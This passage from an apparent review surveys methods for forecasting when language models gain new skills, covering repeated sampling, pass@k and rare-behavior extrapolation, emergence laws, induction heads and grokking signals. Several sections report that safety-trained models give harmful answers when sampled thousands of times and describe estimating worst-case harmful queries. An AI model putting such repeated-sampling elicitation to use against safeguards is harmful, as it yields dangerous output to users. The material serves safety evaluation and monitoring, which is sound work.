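A developer watching for a skill that no model has yet shown usually has only a row of zero scores to work with, and a zero rules out less than it seems to. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately

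p ≈ 3/n

If a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, a success rate of up to 3 percent is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A model with a 3 percent success rate would succeed at least once in its next 100 attempts about 95 percent of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts without a success.

Asking a hundred questions once each puts a limit on the model's average success rate on questions of that kind, but the model could still be reliable on a rare type of question that the test left out. Many tests also use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Repeating such a test gives the same answer every time, so repetition can't measure a success rate.

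Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five open models with safety training on 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. The figures for Phi-4 were 1.0 and 27 percent, so two models with similar greedy scores can differ a lot under repeated sampling. These were failures to refuse rather than new abilities, but a skill that rarely shows in a single answer would likewise be more likely to appear at least once in many samples.

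### Sampling until the model succeeds

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, turned repeated sampling into a forecasting method called PassUntil. For each test question, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random answer from the model and check it immediately.
2. Keep drawing until r answers have passed, where r is usually 1 or 2, or until the number of draws reaches a cap such as 100,000.
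3. If this took K draws, estimate the success rate as r/K.

In principle, this method can measure any success rate, however small, which explains the "infinite resolution" in the title. In practice, the cap on draws and the compute they require set a limit, because a success rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 100,000 draws per success.

The estimate r/K is the value that makes the observed result most likely, but it is too high on average. With r = 1 and a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the average estimate is almost 7 in 1,000, because a lucky early success gives a very high estimate. With r = 2, the average is about twice the true rate, and using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead removes the bias. Overestimating a hazardous skill can be risky because, with r = 1, the bias is largest for the weakest models, which makes the improvement from small to large models look slower than it is.

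To project the success rate forward, Hu and colleagues use the same kind of formula as OpenAI did for GPT-4, with model size N in place of compute:

success rate ≈ e^(−c·N^(−α))

where c and α are positive constants. Plotting ln(−ln(success rate)) against ln N should then give a straight line, which a developer can extend.

The researchers trained two series of models, one on code and the other on a mixture of code and general text. Models in both series had up to 20 training tokens per parameter, so the amount of data grew with model size. The researchers used the models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success rate of one with 2.4 billion. One version of the forecast fits a single curve to the average success rate over all questions, and the other fits a curve to each question and averages the forecasts.

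| Task and training data | Actual success rate | One curve for the average | A curve for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs, code | 5.99% | 6.55% (9% too high) | 5.99% (0.05% too low) |
| Writing short programs, mixture | 4.28% | 5.19% (21% too high) | 4.40% (3% too high) |
| Working out dates, mixture | 0.35% | 0.38% (9% too high) | 0.35% (2% too high) |
| Naming films from emoji, mixture | 0.26% | 0.24% (9% too low) | 0.31% (19% too high) |

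The paper's abstract reports an error of 0.05 percent, the best of the eight results. Even the worst would be a useful forecast, since the smallest models might well have scored zero on an ordinary test. However, the forecast reached only from 1.5 to 2.4 billion parameters, which is 1.6 times the model size and 1.6 times the data, or about 2.6 times the compute. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* notes that the results may not carry over to larger models, where emergence is most prominent.

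For questions so hard that the small models produced too few successes to fit a curve, Hu and colleagues used the loss on a reference answer. On programming questions that the models could sometimes solve, the negative logarithm of the success rate was about 0.22 times the total loss on the reference program. At a total loss of 40 nats, this gives a success rate of about 1 in 7,000, although the model would write that exact program only about 4 times in a billion billion. The success rate is higher because many programs solve the same problem, so the probability of one reference answer can badly understate a model's skill.

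### Where repeated sampling fails

Sampling thousands of answers requires an automatic checker. A computer can quickly run a program against test cases, and in a sealed environment it can test whether an attack on software works, but it can't tell whether a biological protocol would work in a laboratory. The checker's mistakes also limit how low a success rate the method can measure. If the checker wrongly passes 1 bad answer in 10,000 and the true success rate is 1 in 100,000, false passes will outnumber real successes by about ten to one.

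The method also needs a task on which guessing almost never works. With four answer options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and that noise hides small improvements. Short open answers can have a milder form of the same problem. Hu and colleagues removed films with titles such as "It" from their emoji task because a model could produce such a common word by accident. At 100,000 draws per question, random guessing would also find most four-digit codes.

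Success rates don't always follow the formula, either. On five of eight unusual pattern-following tasks from BIG-Bench, improvement sped up as models grew. The other three tasks lacked one or two measurements because the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues call this speeding up "accelerated emergence" and say it remains hard to predict.

They prove that a chain of reasoning steps can't explain it. If each step follows the formula, growth for the whole chain slows down, because it depends increasingly on the hardest step. They suggest instead that a model contains several circuits that can do the task, and that the best one determines its success rate. Suppose a model has two circuits, and at size N, −ln(success rate) is 8·N^(−0.1) for the first and 20·N^(−1) for the second. At sizes 1 and 2, the first circuit works better, and the model succeeds 0.03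 and 0.06 percent of the time. A developer who fits the formula to those two sizes would forecast 0.15 percent at size 8. But at that size the second circuit works better, and the true rate is 8.2 percent, more than 50 times the forecast.

A curve based on two circuits fit the five tasks better, but it has more constants, and the researchers call their test of the idea superficial. Still, the example shows how a forecast can fail even when every measurement behind it is accurate.

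### From a few attempts to many

If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, an attacker who makes k attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Applying this to a set of problems requires the success rate on each problem, because two models with the same average can benefit differently from repeated attempts. For example, two models could both score 1 percent on an ordinary test. If one solves every problem 1 percent of the time, 100 attempts at each will solve about 63 percent of them, but if the other always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest, it will still solve 1 percent.

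Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticize the usual forecast, which fits a straight line on logarithmic axes to success rates at small k, the number of attempts per problem. The points come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The trend at small k may also reflect the easier problems, which stop affecting it as k grows.

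They instead model how success rates vary between problems. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two constants, and fit it directly to the number of successes and failures on each problem. A problem with no successes still adds information, because 500 failures are stronger evidence of a low success rate than five. They also take more samples on the problems that look hardest, since low success rates matter most when k is large. With an average of 1 to 100 samples per problem, they predicted results for up to 1,000 attempts more accurately than earlier methods did.

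A beta distribution gives every problem some chance of being solved, so the forecast approaches 100 percent with enough attempts, even if the model can't solve some of them. The data can't easily correct this. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) points out that sampling cannot resolve success rates below one over the number of samples, and those low rates determine how fast success grows over many attempts. The method also assumes that attempts are independent, so someone who reads the error messages and adjusts the next attempt could do better than the forecast.

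### Projecting rare behaviors to large numbers of queries

A deployed model also receives far more different queries than any test contains. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how the most dangerous query grows more dangerous as the number of queries increases. They first measure, for every query in a small test set, the probability p that it produces the unwanted behavior. They then take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and fit a straight line relating −ln(−ln p) to the logarithm of how rare such a query is. The line implies that the highest probability among n queries follows

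−ln p = A·n^(−γ)

where A and γ are positive constants. This has the same form as the formula for success rates above, with the number of queries in place of model size. Suppose the worst of 100 queries produces the behavior 0.03 percent of the time, and the worst of 1,000 does so 0.25 percent of the time. Then −ln p has fallen from about 8 to 6, a quarter less. Taking off another quarter for each tenfold increase gives about 1.1 percent for the worst of 10,000 queries and 3.4 percent for the worst of 100,000.

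Jones and colleagues tested this method on Claude models with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and with multiple-choice questions about behavior such as seeking power. When they used 900 requests about dangerous substances to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size for those requests, 72 percent did. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts were very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler curve fitted to all the queries.

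In most of these experiments, the target was the probability of one prewritten harmful answer. Calculating this probability takes only a single pass, but it leaves out every other wording of the same information. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the forecasts correctly predicted in 75 percent of cases when the worst query would produce a harmful answer more than half the time.

Angell and colleagues have since made these measurements with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They sample in a way that makes the rare behavior more common, then correct the result statistically. With this method, 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a test with only one wording per request measures very little.

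Jones and colleagues kept the model fixed and assumed that later queries would resemble the test queries. Their forecasts therefore apply to heavier use of the same model, not to the abilities of a model trained on more data. The obvious way to adapt their method to staged-data monitoring would be to repeat the measurement at each checkpoint and fit a second trend across checkpoints, but the errors of the two extrapolations would compound.

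### When easy and hard questions cancel out

Multiple-choice tests need a different approach, because guessing gives a score well above zero. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 open models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. They scored each answer with

score = −(1 − q)²

where q is the probability the model gives to the correct option, after rescaling so that the options add up to 1. A perfect answer scores 0, and an even guess among four options scores −0.56.

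As training compute grew, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, in a U shape, while scores on the easiest questions rose, fell and then rose again. Before the overall score starts to rise, the two trends roughly cancel, so a flat average can hide large changes in opposite directions. The overall score starts to rise about when scores on the easiest questions begin their second rise.

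One question in the easiest group asks which food comes from cacao seeds. Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters gave the correct answer, chocolate, probabilities of 37, 71 and 32 percent. One question in the hardest group asks how many of 35 problems a student can miss and still score 80 percent. The same three models gave the correct answer, 7, probabilities of 17, 4 and 8 percent. Wu and Lo suggest that hard questions often contain a distraction, such as a "not" that small models overlook, so a model can get worse by learning to answer the wrong question. They compare the pattern on easy questions to double descent.

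The sorting could produce part of the pattern, because the researchers judged difficulty by the scores of the models below the takeoff point and then plotted those same models. Suppose the smallest models guess evenly, slightly larger ones guess confidently but are right only as often as chance, and still larger ones become less sure again. Questions that the confident models happened to get right would then end up in the easy group. That group's average score would rise and fall without any change in ability, and the hard group's would do the opposite. The cacao question fits this explanation as well as it fits double descent. However, the pattern did not appear on three tasks without a takeoff, although the researchers sorted those questions in the same way. Sorting the questions with half of the models and plotting the other half would help show whether the sorting contributes to the pattern.

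Their forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, works in five steps:

1. Sort the questions into easy, medium and hard groups, using only models below the takeoff point.
2. Fit one polynomial in the logarithm of compute to the easy group's scores and another to the hard group's. The easy group's polynomial has degree five, which allows several bends, and the hard group's has degree two, which allows one.
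3. Extend both curves to higher compute.
4. Average the two, on the assumption that overall performance lies between them.
5. Convert the average into accuracy, using the relation between score and accuracy in the smaller models.

On MMLU, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the rise, while an S-shaped curve fitted to accuracy did not. On an arithmetic task, the S-shaped curve did reasonably well but missed the acceleration. On a test of analogies, Slice-and-Sandwich overestimated the rise, and the S-shaped curve's forecast stayed flat.

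These results are weaker evidence for early warning than they look. Wu and Lo picked the takeoff point by hand from the full curve, for example at about 3 × 10²² operations for MMLU. A developer in the middle of a training run has only part of the curve and wouldn't know that the next model is about to improve. Wu and Lo also chose polynomials based on the shapes they expected, and a fifth-degree polynomial rises or falls steeply soon after its last data point. On MMLU, the forecast was too high for the easy group and too low for the hard group, so the average was more accurate than either, which may not happen on another task. The 56 models also came from many developers who used different training data, so they differed in more than compute.

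A cautious monitor can sort questions by difficulty without relying on the forecast. Plotting scores separately for easy and hard questions requires nothing extra, and strong opposing trends would be a reason not to be reassured by a flat average.

### Bringing a skill forward by fine-tuning

The methods so far look for faint signs of a skill in an unchanged model. Snell and colleagues instead make the skill appear early. Their target is the few-shot case, in which a model sees only a handful of solved examples in its prompt. They describe performance with a line that is flat at first and then rises:

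performance = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score at chance level, and A is the slope of the rise. The skill emerges at loss E, where the line bends. Since loss falls during training, a higher E means the skill emerges earlier.

Fine-tuning a checkpoint on the task moves the bend to a higher loss, and more fine-tuning data moves it further. Checkpoints of different sizes with the same pretraining loss behaved alike, both before and after fine-tuning. The relation between the number of fine-tuning examples, D, and the point of emergence is

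E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

with constants k, α and C. Snell and colleagues call this an emergence law. To predict the few-shot case, they set D to the number of examples in the prompt, which was between five and seven on their main tasks.

Suppose a developer's best model has reached a loss of 2.0 nats and still scores at chance. When the developer fine-tunes its checkpoints, the skill appears at 2.45 nats with 3,200 examples, 2.25 nats with 800 and 2.08 nats with 200. These points fit k = 0.01, α = 2 and C = 1.8, using natural logarithms. Setting D, the number of examples, to 5 gives 1.83 nats, so the model should gain the skill without fine-tuning when its loss reaches that level. Based on the data exponent from Kaplan and colleagues, that would take about 2.6 times as much pretraining data.

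In practice, the researchers fit all the constants together to the raw scores, giving more weight to small fine-tuning sets because they are closest to the few-shot case. They can also allow for the small jump in score that every fine-tuned model gets from learning trivial patterns. For example, always giving the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

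### How well the emergence law worked

Snell and colleagues fitted the law to six to nine checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model from OpenLLaMA, an open model family. The checkpoints were taken between 10 billion and 1 trillion training tokens. They used checkpoints of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to find where the skills actually emerged. Besides MMLU and GSM8K, the tasks were CoLA, which tests whether a sentence is grammatical, and CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the actual point of emergence.

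All four did. The table gives the losses in nats. The last column shows the gap in compute between the weakest set of checkpoints that still gave a successful forecast and the first model that had the skill.

| Task | Predicted loss | True loss | Stated 90 percent range | Lead in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 1.825–1.869 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 1.813–2.003 | 3.9 times |
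| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 1.712–1.804 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.781–1.843 | 1.9 times |

The predictions and the ranges came from separate procedures, which is why the GSM8K prediction falls just outside its own range. More importantly, two of the four ranges missed the true value. On MMLU the skill emerged later than the whole range, an error that would only make a developer more cautious than necessary. On CoLA it emerged earlier, at a higher loss than any in the range. Four tasks are too few to measure the ranges' reliability, but these results don't support treating them as 90 percent safe.

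The tolerance of 0.1 nats is also wide. Near these losses, with the same exponent as before, lowering the loss by 0.1 nats takes about 1.8 times as much data. At a fixed model size, a prediction could therefore count as a success with an error nearly as large as the 1.9-fold lead on CommonsenseQA. The actual errors were smaller, between 0.003 and 0.064 nats.

Forecasts made further ahead than the successful lead often failed badly. Leaving out the last checkpoint on CommonsenseQA raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. The stated range then missed the true point by at least 0.86 nats, so it didn't show that the forecast was unreliable. On MMLU, leaving out a third checkpoint raised the error from 0.08 to 0.66 nats. A developer who doesn't yet know when the skill will arrive can't tell whether a forecast is being made too early to be reliable.

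The GSM8K lead is not clear-cut. It comes from a prediction that succeeded with four checkpoints left out, but leaving out only three gave an error of 0.110 nats, just over the limit. Judging by the larger models, three of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints had also already passed the point of emergence, although they scored below 3 percent and would have looked like failures at the time.

The error also depended on which examples were randomly chosen for fine-tuning. The researchers drew two random subsets of each size. On CommonsenseQA, the error was 1.56 nats using only the first draw and 0.04 using only the second. The smallest subsets were especially important on CommonsenseQA and CoLA, so a team applying the method should draw several small subsets and check whether their results agree. However, repeating the fine-tuning doesn't account for the random differences between pretraining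 runs that Baherwani and colleagues found.

### A forecast for a harder skill

Snell and colleagues also applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved 0.04, 0.04 and 0.16 percent of them. After fine-tuning, the larger models showed a rise similar to the one on the easier tasks. The law predicted that the skill would emerge at a loss about 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter model.

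To express this as a model size, the researchers fitted a curve with three constants to the losses of four Llama 2 models, which they read off a published plot. They estimated about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. A different way of calculating the uncertainty widened the range to 225 to 830 billion. They had no larger model trained on the same data, so the forecast remains untested. It also assumes the training data stays at 2 trillion tokens, so it applies to larger models rather than longer training runs.

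In another experiment, more relevant to staged-data monitoring, Snell and colleagues compared OpenLLaMA with a second version trained on different text, measuring the loss of both on a common validation set. They correctly predicted from the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints alone that the second version would gain MMLU ability at a higher loss than the first. A developer might use the same comparison to check whether a planned change in the training mixture would make a hazardous skill appear earlier.

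The researchers don't know why fine-tuning moves the point of emergence. It may speed up a change that pretraining would have produced later, or it may expose something the model had already learned. Changing the prompt, or training a short artificial prompt while keeping the model's parameters fixed, had almost no effect. A very small update to the parameters worked about as well as full fine-tuning. If fine-tuning exposes existing knowledge, the early bend in performance is itself a warning, because anyone who can fine-tune the model can use the skill at that point.

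They also doubt that the method will work as well for skills that combine many abilities, such as those an agent needs for a long task. A few hundred examples can teach a model how to answer exam questions, but probably not how to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes. Many of the most worrying skills, including autonomous cyberattacks, are of this kind. If a model stays at chance on such a skill after fine-tuning, the skill could be far off, or the fine-tuning may just have been too weak to bring it out.

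No one seems to have independently replicated the emergence law on a frontier model or a hazardous task. Some later work instead looks for measurements in small models that track the skill of large ones. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes one called rBridge, which weights a small model's loss on the target task using a frontier model's written reasoning. This can help developers choose between training recipes, but it is harder to apply to a skill that no model has, because experts would have to write the reasoning.

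### Testing for a hazard without creating it

Applying the emergence law directly to a dangerous skill would require the developer to collect hundreds of worked examples of the hazardous task and train models to do it. If the experiment succeeds, it produces a dangerous model earlier than ordinary training would have, along with a dataset that others could use to train their own. Repeated sampling creates a smaller version of this problem, because a successful search produces a working answer to the hazardous task.

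Fine-tuning to reveal a behavior can also mislead. Jones and colleagues warn that optimizing for a behavior can turn up cases too rare to matter in practice, while a poor search can miss real ones. A developer who finds nothing therefore has to ask whether the training examples and settings were good enough.

The usual alternative is a harmless proxy, such as a course-level biology exam or a hacking exercise built for students. A proxy is safer to share and often easier to check automatically. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* cites work in which early results on some language tasks predicted later abilities. However, a proxy's link to the hazard is uncertain. Answering questions about a laboratory method is easier than fixing one that has gone wrong, so a proxy score can rise long before the dangerous skill develops and cause a false alarm. The score can also stay flat if the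 dangerous skill depends on details that the proxy leaves out.

The link between a proxy skill and a hazardous one can be measured only in models that have some of both, and no such models exist before the hazard arrives. Until then, a developer can take pairs of harmless tasks, one easy to test and one closer in structure to the hazard, and measure how far past models' performance on the first was ahead of their performance on the second. That gap is a better basis for a warning than the proxy score alone, although the gap for the hazard itself may differ. It may also change when developers filter hazardous text out of the training data, since a model can then keep improving at general biology without learning the dangerous part.

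## Internal changes that come before a capability

The tests described so far evaluate a model's outputs. A developer can also inspect the model's internal activity, which may give an earlier signal if part of the mechanism behind a skill forms before the skill works. The best-studied example is the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. This ability isn't dangerous, but researchers know which part of its mechanism forms first and have used that part to make forecasts.

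### How a model learns to continue a pattern

Suppose a model has read the tokens A B C A B and has to predict the next one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers work together to predict C:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of C then also holds the information that B came before it.
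2. At the second B, an induction head in a later layer searches for an earlier position that followed a B, and finds C.
3. The induction head raises the probability that the next token is C.

This works for any tokens, even random ones. The search in step 2 uses the information copied in step 1, so the previous-token head is a natural precursor to watch. Ordinary one-layer models never form this circuit because they have no later layer for step 2.

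In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Over the same period, the models got much better at using long contexts, and the gap between their loss on the 50th and the 500th token of a text grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. To test whether the induction heads caused this improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the attention mechanism so that a single layer could match on the previous token. One-layer models then gained the ability to use long contexts, and deeper models gained it earlier. The evidence is weaker for large models, partly because the researchers had only about 15 checkpoints of each.

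A developer can estimate when induction heads will form before training even starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted this formula:

training tokens needed ≈ 574,000 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

B is the number of sequences in each batch, and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. The formula closely fits models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters (a correlation of 0.986), and model size made no significant difference. With 1,024-token sequences, it gives about 46 million tokens for batches of 16 and about 407 million for batches of 512. But the larger batches need fewer steps, about 780 instead of 2,800, so anyone monitoring training has to specify whether they are counting tokens or steps. The heads never formed when sequences had 16 tokens or fewer, or when too few sequences contained repeated pairs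 of tokens.

### Forecasting individual runs

The formula gives the same prediction for every seed. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested whether the previous-token head could predict when each run would learn to copy. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in seed. Their artificial language repeated sequences at varying distances, so a model couldn't copy by always looking back a fixed number of tokens. Howe counted copying as learned when repetition lowered the loss on random sequences by at least 2 nats in two consecutive tests. The warning threshold was a score of 0.10 on a measure of how strongly a first-layer head attends to the preceding token.

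The skill appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, about 15 percent of the run, and runs with earlier alarms almost always gained the skill earlier (a rank correlation of 0.977). A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, even though Howe chose its threshold with hindsight, and in at least one run it came 25 steps after the skill appeared. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that an alarm is useful, since a signal that changes at the same moment as the skill would also have an almost perfect correlation.

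Howe then turned the alarm into a forecast with a range and tested it on new runs. For the last three tests in the table, Howe fixed the range before training the models.

| What was new | Predicted arrival | Arrivals within the range |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 15 of 15 |
| Wider model, less repetition | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 |
| Different artificial language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 |
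| Different learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 |

The last test used a different rule because the fixed lead had broken down. Halving the learning rate or the batch size made the gap between alarm and skill about 2.3 times longer. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that the alarm typically came at 84 percent of the time to arrival, so

arrival step ≈ 1.19 × alarm step

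An alarm at step 5,000 would predict that the capability appears at about step 5,950. Five successes out of five are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 55 percent. Howe also has no tested explanation for the ratio.

If the ratio held for a large model training at a steady pace, the alarm would go off on about day 51 for a skill that appeared on day 60. The developer would also need closely spaced checkpoints to detect the alarm in time. If the data doubled from each checkpoint to the next, a checkpoint would fall between the alarm and the skill only about one time in four.

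Public models show the same sequence, though much less precisely. Howe examined checkpoints from seven series in three model families (Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2), and in all three the previous-token head formed before the copying skill. In OLMo-2, the head but not the skill was present at 1 billion tokens, and the next checkpoint was at 21 billion. All five Pythia series gained the skill at the same checkpoint, about 2.1 billion tokens into training. That agrees with Aoyama and colleagues, since the five used the same batch and sequence sizes, but it means public checkpoints can't test forecasts for individual seeds. The smallest Pythia model also partly lost its induction heads later in training, so a model may not keep a skill it has gained.

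### False alarms in blocked runs

To count false alarms, Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn to copy. Ten were trained on data without repetition, and five had only one layer. None of them set off a false alarm. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form even without repetition and cause some, but the artificial language was so simple that the head was useful only for copying.

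Howe therefore built a language to trigger false alarms. In this language, the previous token helps determine the next one, so a previous-token head is useful even if the model never learns to copy. The simple alarm sounded in all 10 blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400. Natural language probably causes the same problem. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) points out that previous-token heads can form for other reasons, such as assembling words from fragments.

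To fix this, Howe required both the previous-token head and a slight improvement in copying to appear in the same test. Neither sign is reliable alone, as the slight improvement also caused brief false alarms in 2 of 10 runs. Together they caused no false alarms in the ten blocked runs, and in ten runs where the skill did arrive, they appeared a median of 1,900 steps before it. Howe chose this combination before seeing the results, which makes its success more convincing.

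The combined alarm had no false alarms in 33 blocked runs across both languages. By the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9 percent. That limit applies only to runs like these, and the simple alarm also had a perfect record until Howe changed the language.

### Failures in the grokking experiments

The same project includes 466 grokking runs, in which networks first memorize their training examples and generalize much later. Some were transformers learning modular arithmetic, and others were simple networks classifying handwritten digits. On ordinary digit runs, a forecaster that combined several measurements predicted generalization a median of 10,400 steps in advance, about 60 percent of the delay before generalization.

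However, the forecaster stopped working when Howe changed how the networks were trained. It had learned to avoid false alarms partly by checking the overall size of the network's parameters, and the new training method held that size at a level where ordinary runs never generalize. A cruder measure of what the network had learned still gave warning well in advance, but it was more prone to false alarms. Tuning a forecaster to avoid false alarms under one training method can therefore make it miss the capability under another.

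Thresholds fitted on either arithmetic or digits didn't work on the other. On one set of arithmetic runs, no forecaster could keep false alarms to 5 percent, because some networks that were blocked from generalizing showed more apparent progress than networks that were about to generalize.

The most promising signal needed no labeled data and no knowledge of the mechanism, which would have made it attractive for unfamiliar hazards. In validation, it gave a lead of 34,200 steps. It would have looked like the project's best result without a confirmation test that Howe had specified in advance. In that test, it raised false alarms in new blocked runs and turned out to detect mainly the change in training method.

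### Other signals, and which ones made forecasts

Researchers have proposed many other early signals for grokking, but they found most of them by looking back at finished runs. The best understood are two progress measures that Nanda, Chan and colleagues built for a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). They found that the trained network represents numbers as positions on a circle and adds them by rotation. On a circle with 113 positions, adding 50 and 80 means moving 130 positions, which ends at position 17. The network does this at five "key frequencies," each a different rate of rotation around the circle.

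Restricted loss is the loss when the researchers remove every frequency except these five, so it measures how well the general method works alone. Excluded loss is the loss on training examples when they remove the five, so it measures how much the network still relies on memorization. Both changed gradually before accuracy on new examples jumped. The jump came after the network had learned the general method, while weight decay was removing the memorized answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports a similar sequence for other mathematical operations.

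The measures show that a gradual internal change can underlie a sudden jump in performance, but they were not forecasts. Nanda and colleagues had to study the finished network to find out which frequencies to track, and a developer in the middle of a training run wouldn't have that information.

Oscillations in the training loss can appear much earlier. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The models with stronger oscillations in the first 400 steps tended to be the ones that generalized by step 10,000. The oscillations hint at whether grokking will occur, but not when. The evidence is a visual comparison of two charts, without error rates. Some high learning rates also produced oscillations without grokking.

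The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how precisely a network's parameters have to be set to keep its loss low. Around a minimum of the loss,

volume of settings with loss within ε of the minimum ≈ constant · ε^λ

up to a slowly varying factor. Reducing ε to a tenth shrinks the volume 100-fold if λ = 2 and 100,000-fold if λ = 5. Researchers estimate λ by sampling parameter settings near a checkpoint, so they don't need to know which circuit is forming. Its curve changes at the same points as known stages of development in transformers. Barez and colleagues note, however, that researchers have matched these changes to events only after training, and have not yet shown that the coefficient can predict a transition in advance.

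### Spectral signals

Several papers from 2026 look for warnings in the spectrum of a network's activity, meaning how its variation is spread across different directions or patterns of change. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, report false alarms as well as lead times. They record the probabilities that a network gives to the correct answers on 100 training examples, and fit a simple linear model to how those probabilities change over a short stretch of training. A poor fit suggests that the network is reorganizing. They tested three alarm rules on new seeds, in 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not:

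| Error of the linear model | Grokking runs detected | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times the baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times the baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not reported |

Only 4 of 10 alarms were correct under the middle rule, which the researchers had chosen as their standard. On a different set of seeds, the same rule raised almost no alarms and detected nothing. Some of the alarms counted as false may have been correct, because the runs stopped at 6,000 steps and a few might have grokked later. Even so, a rule whose results vary this much between sets of seeds isn't ready for a training run that a developer can do only once.

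*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures how evenly a network's activity is spread across directions. This measure, spectral entropy, is 1 when the spread is perfectly even and 0 when all the variation lies in one direction. In all ten seeds, it fell sharply before grokking, with an average lead of 1,020 steps. The researchers then interfered with the fall by mixing the internal representations of different examples. This delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps, so the fall is probably more than a side effect.

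They also tested the signal as a forecast by fitting a formula to runs from nine seeds and predicting when the tenth would grok. The average error was about 3 percent, but that figure is for forecasts made at the last step before grokking, when there is almost nothing left to predict. For forecasts made throughout the run, the 95 percent range was about 6,000 steps either way, while grokking came at step 14,360 on average. Always guessing the average would give a range of about 8,000 steps either way, by a rough calculation from the variation between seeds, so the signal narrows the forecast only modestly. Entropy also fell in simpler networks that never grokked, so the signal would have wrongly predicted grokking in them.

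A very early signal can be even less useful for predicting timing. *Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) derives a ratio that marks when a network's internal representation can first split into distinct clusters. In a grokking run, the ratio had passed its critical value by step 100, about 8,400 steps before test accuracy moved. But the delay depended heavily on weight decay. Under Yang's fitted relation, halving the weight decay makes the delay about 2.3 times longer, and in three runs without weight decay the transition never happened. Monitoring this ratio would therefore show that the skill had become possible, but not whether it was 1,000 or 100,000 steps away.

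Even closely related measurements can change at different times. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tracks how much the product of two attention weight matrices depends on the order of multiplication. This quantity peaked before grokking, while the gap between the two largest components of the spectrum kept widening long afterward. Whether a signal counts as early can depend just as much on how we define the capability's arrival. In one unstable run on a bracket-matching task, accuracy first passed 98 percent at step 900 but stayed above it only from step 11,900. A signal at step 5,000 would come 4,100 steps after accuracy first passed 98 percent, but 6,900 steps before it stayed there.

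### The order in which models gain skills

If models gain skills in a predictable order, a monitor could also use one skill as a warning of another. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose that they do, and call this the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis. They tested checkpoints of open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 tasks, from copying a word to translating it and reversing the letters. They counted a skill as learned when accuracy reached 80 percent.

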